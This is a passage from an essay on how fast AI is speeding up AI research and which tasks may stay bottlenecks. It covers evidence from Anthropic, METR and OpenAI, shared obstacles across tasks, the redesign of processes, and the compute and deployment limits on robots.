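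Cotra (2026) concludes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. The threshold is progress at twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much, with AI plausibly causing the speedup. Outsiders can't properly check this conclusion. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

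The pace of AI progress doubled although growth in training compute did not speed up. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) treats this as evidence against the most extreme view of bottlenecks, on which more research labour achieves almost nothing without more computing power for experiments. The doubling is consistent with a milder view, which Davidson finds more plausible, that computing power will cap progress at several times today's pace. Such a cap would rule out a runaway explosion but still let the tail shrink several times faster.

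A second clue comes from Anthropic, which reports in *When AI builds itself* that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company warns that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Suppose engineers used to spend half their time coding, and each piece of code needed a fixed amount of other work. Even if AI made coding instant, they could then use only twice as much code. The eightfold increase suggests that extra code can partly make up for other work, for example by letting researchers test ideas they would once have discarded. If the elasticity of substitution between coding and everything else were 1, research output would rise by the square root of eight, or 2.8-fold. Kwa, in *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x*, likewise argues for a gain of more than twofold for individual researchers.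 That assumes the extra code is as useful as the old.

OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's record of log-perplexity on its own code in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Log-perplexity measures how badly a model predicts unseen text, in this case after pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated for METR that it fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and about seven times as fast, by 0.156 a year, after that.

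The acceleration may have little to do with AI systems doing research. In *gw's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research at once. If so, the steep decline is a one-time catch-up and should flatten when the backlog runs out. This explanation will look much weaker if the decline continues through 2027. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports a concern that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. He notes that OpenAI used only a small amount of test data, but doubts that this explains the curve.

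Better prediction doesn't translate directly into more automated tasks either. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 for capability. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for good results. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss leaves that stage out. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), two broader capability indices show no break in trend like the one in OpenAI's curve. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how well they use longer answers.

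A doubling of the pace at Anthropic is therefore better evidence about the tail than a sevenfold change in pretraining loss, but it applies only to work that AI can do on a computer. If progress on that work stays twice as fast, a task that would have become feasible in twenty years becomes feasible in ten, but a nurse's or an electrician's tasks may not become feasible any sooner.

### One system, many tasks

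The last tasks could also be automated at the same time if they share an obstacle. Suppose people still do 100 tasks, and each year researchers have a 10 per cent chance of overcoming any given obstacle. Each task then takes ten years to automate on average, whether or not the tasks share an obstacle, but the expected wait for the last one is much longer if each task has its own.

| Obstacles | Average wait for a task | Average wait for the last task |
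|---|---|---|
| Each task has its own | 10 years | 50 years |
| 95 tasks share one, five have their own | 10 years | 24 years |
| All 100 tasks share one | 10 years | 10 years |

In an economy with weak links, the last column matters more. The shared obstacle also makes the outcome more uncertain. Even after twenty years, there is a 12 per cent chance that machines can do none of the 100 tasks.

AI doesn't learn a job by doing it, as a new employee does, and this obstacle seems to be common to much office work. Ou reports in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that three recent models (two versions of Gemini 4 and Claude Fable 5.2) are the first to improve substantially over ten plays of the same board game. If that ability carried over to offices, it would help with thousands of tasks at once. But an office is much harder to learn from than a game with fixed rules,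 because nobody may ever say whether a decision was right.

Epoch AI's attempt to automate its own work also suggests broad progress. In an early trial, AI failed every task that an Epoch researcher gave it. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the best models now score 65 per cent on a larger set of tasks, which range from graphic design to planning research projects. The tasks in the two trials differ, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. The score is roughly the share of requirements the models met, not the share of tasks they finished.

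Progress may be broad only where developers have trained for it. In Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, three of four measures sped up around the time developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. The fourth, based on unusual machine-learning problems, stayed on its old trend. It gives models five attempts at each problem and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent training may not have focused on such conditions. Consistent with this, Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models on easy questions and found that failing one hardly predicted failing closely related ones.

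The middle row of the table is therefore more realistic than the last. A general AI system could quickly automate most of the remaining computer work, leaving a few unrelated tasks that each need their own solution. Developers can work on those tasks in parallel only if they can identify them.

### Changing the process

Sometimes a hard task doesn't have to be automated, because a different process can avoid it. In the 1960s, machines crushed ripe tomatoes when picking them and could not leave the unripe ones on the plant. Plant breeders in California developed a tougher tomato that ripened all at once, so a machine could cut down the whole plant and shake off the fruit. By the end of the decade, machines harvested nearly all of the state's tomatoes for canning and sauce.

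Weak links encourage this kind of redesign because scarce work becomes expensive. Suppose a builder can spend $20 million on a factory that makes prewired walls, which save 80 hours of an electrician's time on each house. If the builder puts up 1,000 houses a year and electricians cost $50 an hour, it recovers the money in five years. If automation elsewhere raises their pay to $150 an hour, the builder recovers it in 20 months. The models that hold the list of tasks fixed leave out much of this response, so they may overstate how long a bottleneck lasts.

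AI can make redesign easier by replacing a physical step with a calculation. Biologists used to need long laboratory work to find a protein's shape. AlphaFold2, an AI system from Google DeepMind, predicts the shape from the protein's chemical sequence, so no robot had to learn the laboratory work. A 2026 study by Hill and Stein, which Bazzichi and colleagues cite, found that basic research then increased on proteins whose shape had been unknown, relative to those whose shape was already known. Predicting a protein's shape doesn't shorten a drug's trials in patients, however, so the redesign moved the bottleneck to a later step.

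Redesign works only if buyers accept a different product. Workers still pick most American fresh-market tomatoes by hand, because shoppers care about bruises that don't matter in a sauce. Redesign works even less well where people want a human to do the task, as with a judge's ruling or company for a patient with dementia. New processes also take time to build and test, and hospitals, houses and railways last for decades. Redesign is therefore most promising for hard tasks in factories, warehouses and laboratories, where the customer sees only the result.

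### Robots

Physical tasks could share an obstacle too. An electrician, a cleaner and a kitchen worker do very different work, but they all need to see, move and handle objects. If one kind of robot could do these things about as well as a person, firms wouldn't need a separate machine for each job.

Computing power is a smaller obstacle to this than it may seem. Bara cites estimates that a language model's reasoning takes 10^11 to 10^13 operations a second, while controlling a robot in real time takes 10^15 to 10^18. Suppose robots worked all the hours that the world's 3.6 billion workers do now, at 2,000 hours a year per worker. About 800 million robots would be running at any moment, and they would need roughly 80 to 80,000 times the world's AI computing capacity in 2025. Reaching that level would take 6 to 16 years if capacity doubled every year, or 22 to 57 years if it grew by 22 per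 cent a year, as in Bara's example.

Deploying robots is harder to speed up. A developer can release a new language model to millions of users in a day, but factories have to build every robot, and robots wear out. Testing is also slow, because a badly made electrical joint may take years to overheat, and running more robots doesn't make it fail sooner. Better simulations would help, but engineers have to check them against real houses first. Trammell's argument about work that has to happen in order therefore applies more strongly to wiring than to software.

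The evidence for faster AI research all comes from software. OpenAI's curve measures predictions of computer code, and METR's assessment covers the development of AI models. Automated researchers might also improve robots by writing better control software or designing cheaper hands, but a doubling of progress in language models doesn't show that they are doing so. Until they do, giving physical workers better tools may help more than trying to replace them. Bara suggests investing in such tools and in exoskeletons, which would raise these workers' output and relieve the bottleneck while they keep their jobs.

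Physical work also matters for the feedback loops. Trammell and Korinek conclude that fully automating production, so that machines can build more machines, would raise growth dramatically even if people still did the research. Automating research would speed up that change but might not bring it about alone. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* estimates a chance of about 50 per cent that better software alone could keep AI progress accelerating, compared with about 65 per cent for better chip technology and 80 per cent for producing more chips. Producing more chips, the loop with the highest estimate, also depends most on physical tasks because it needs factories, power stations and people to build them, while better software needs mostly computer work.
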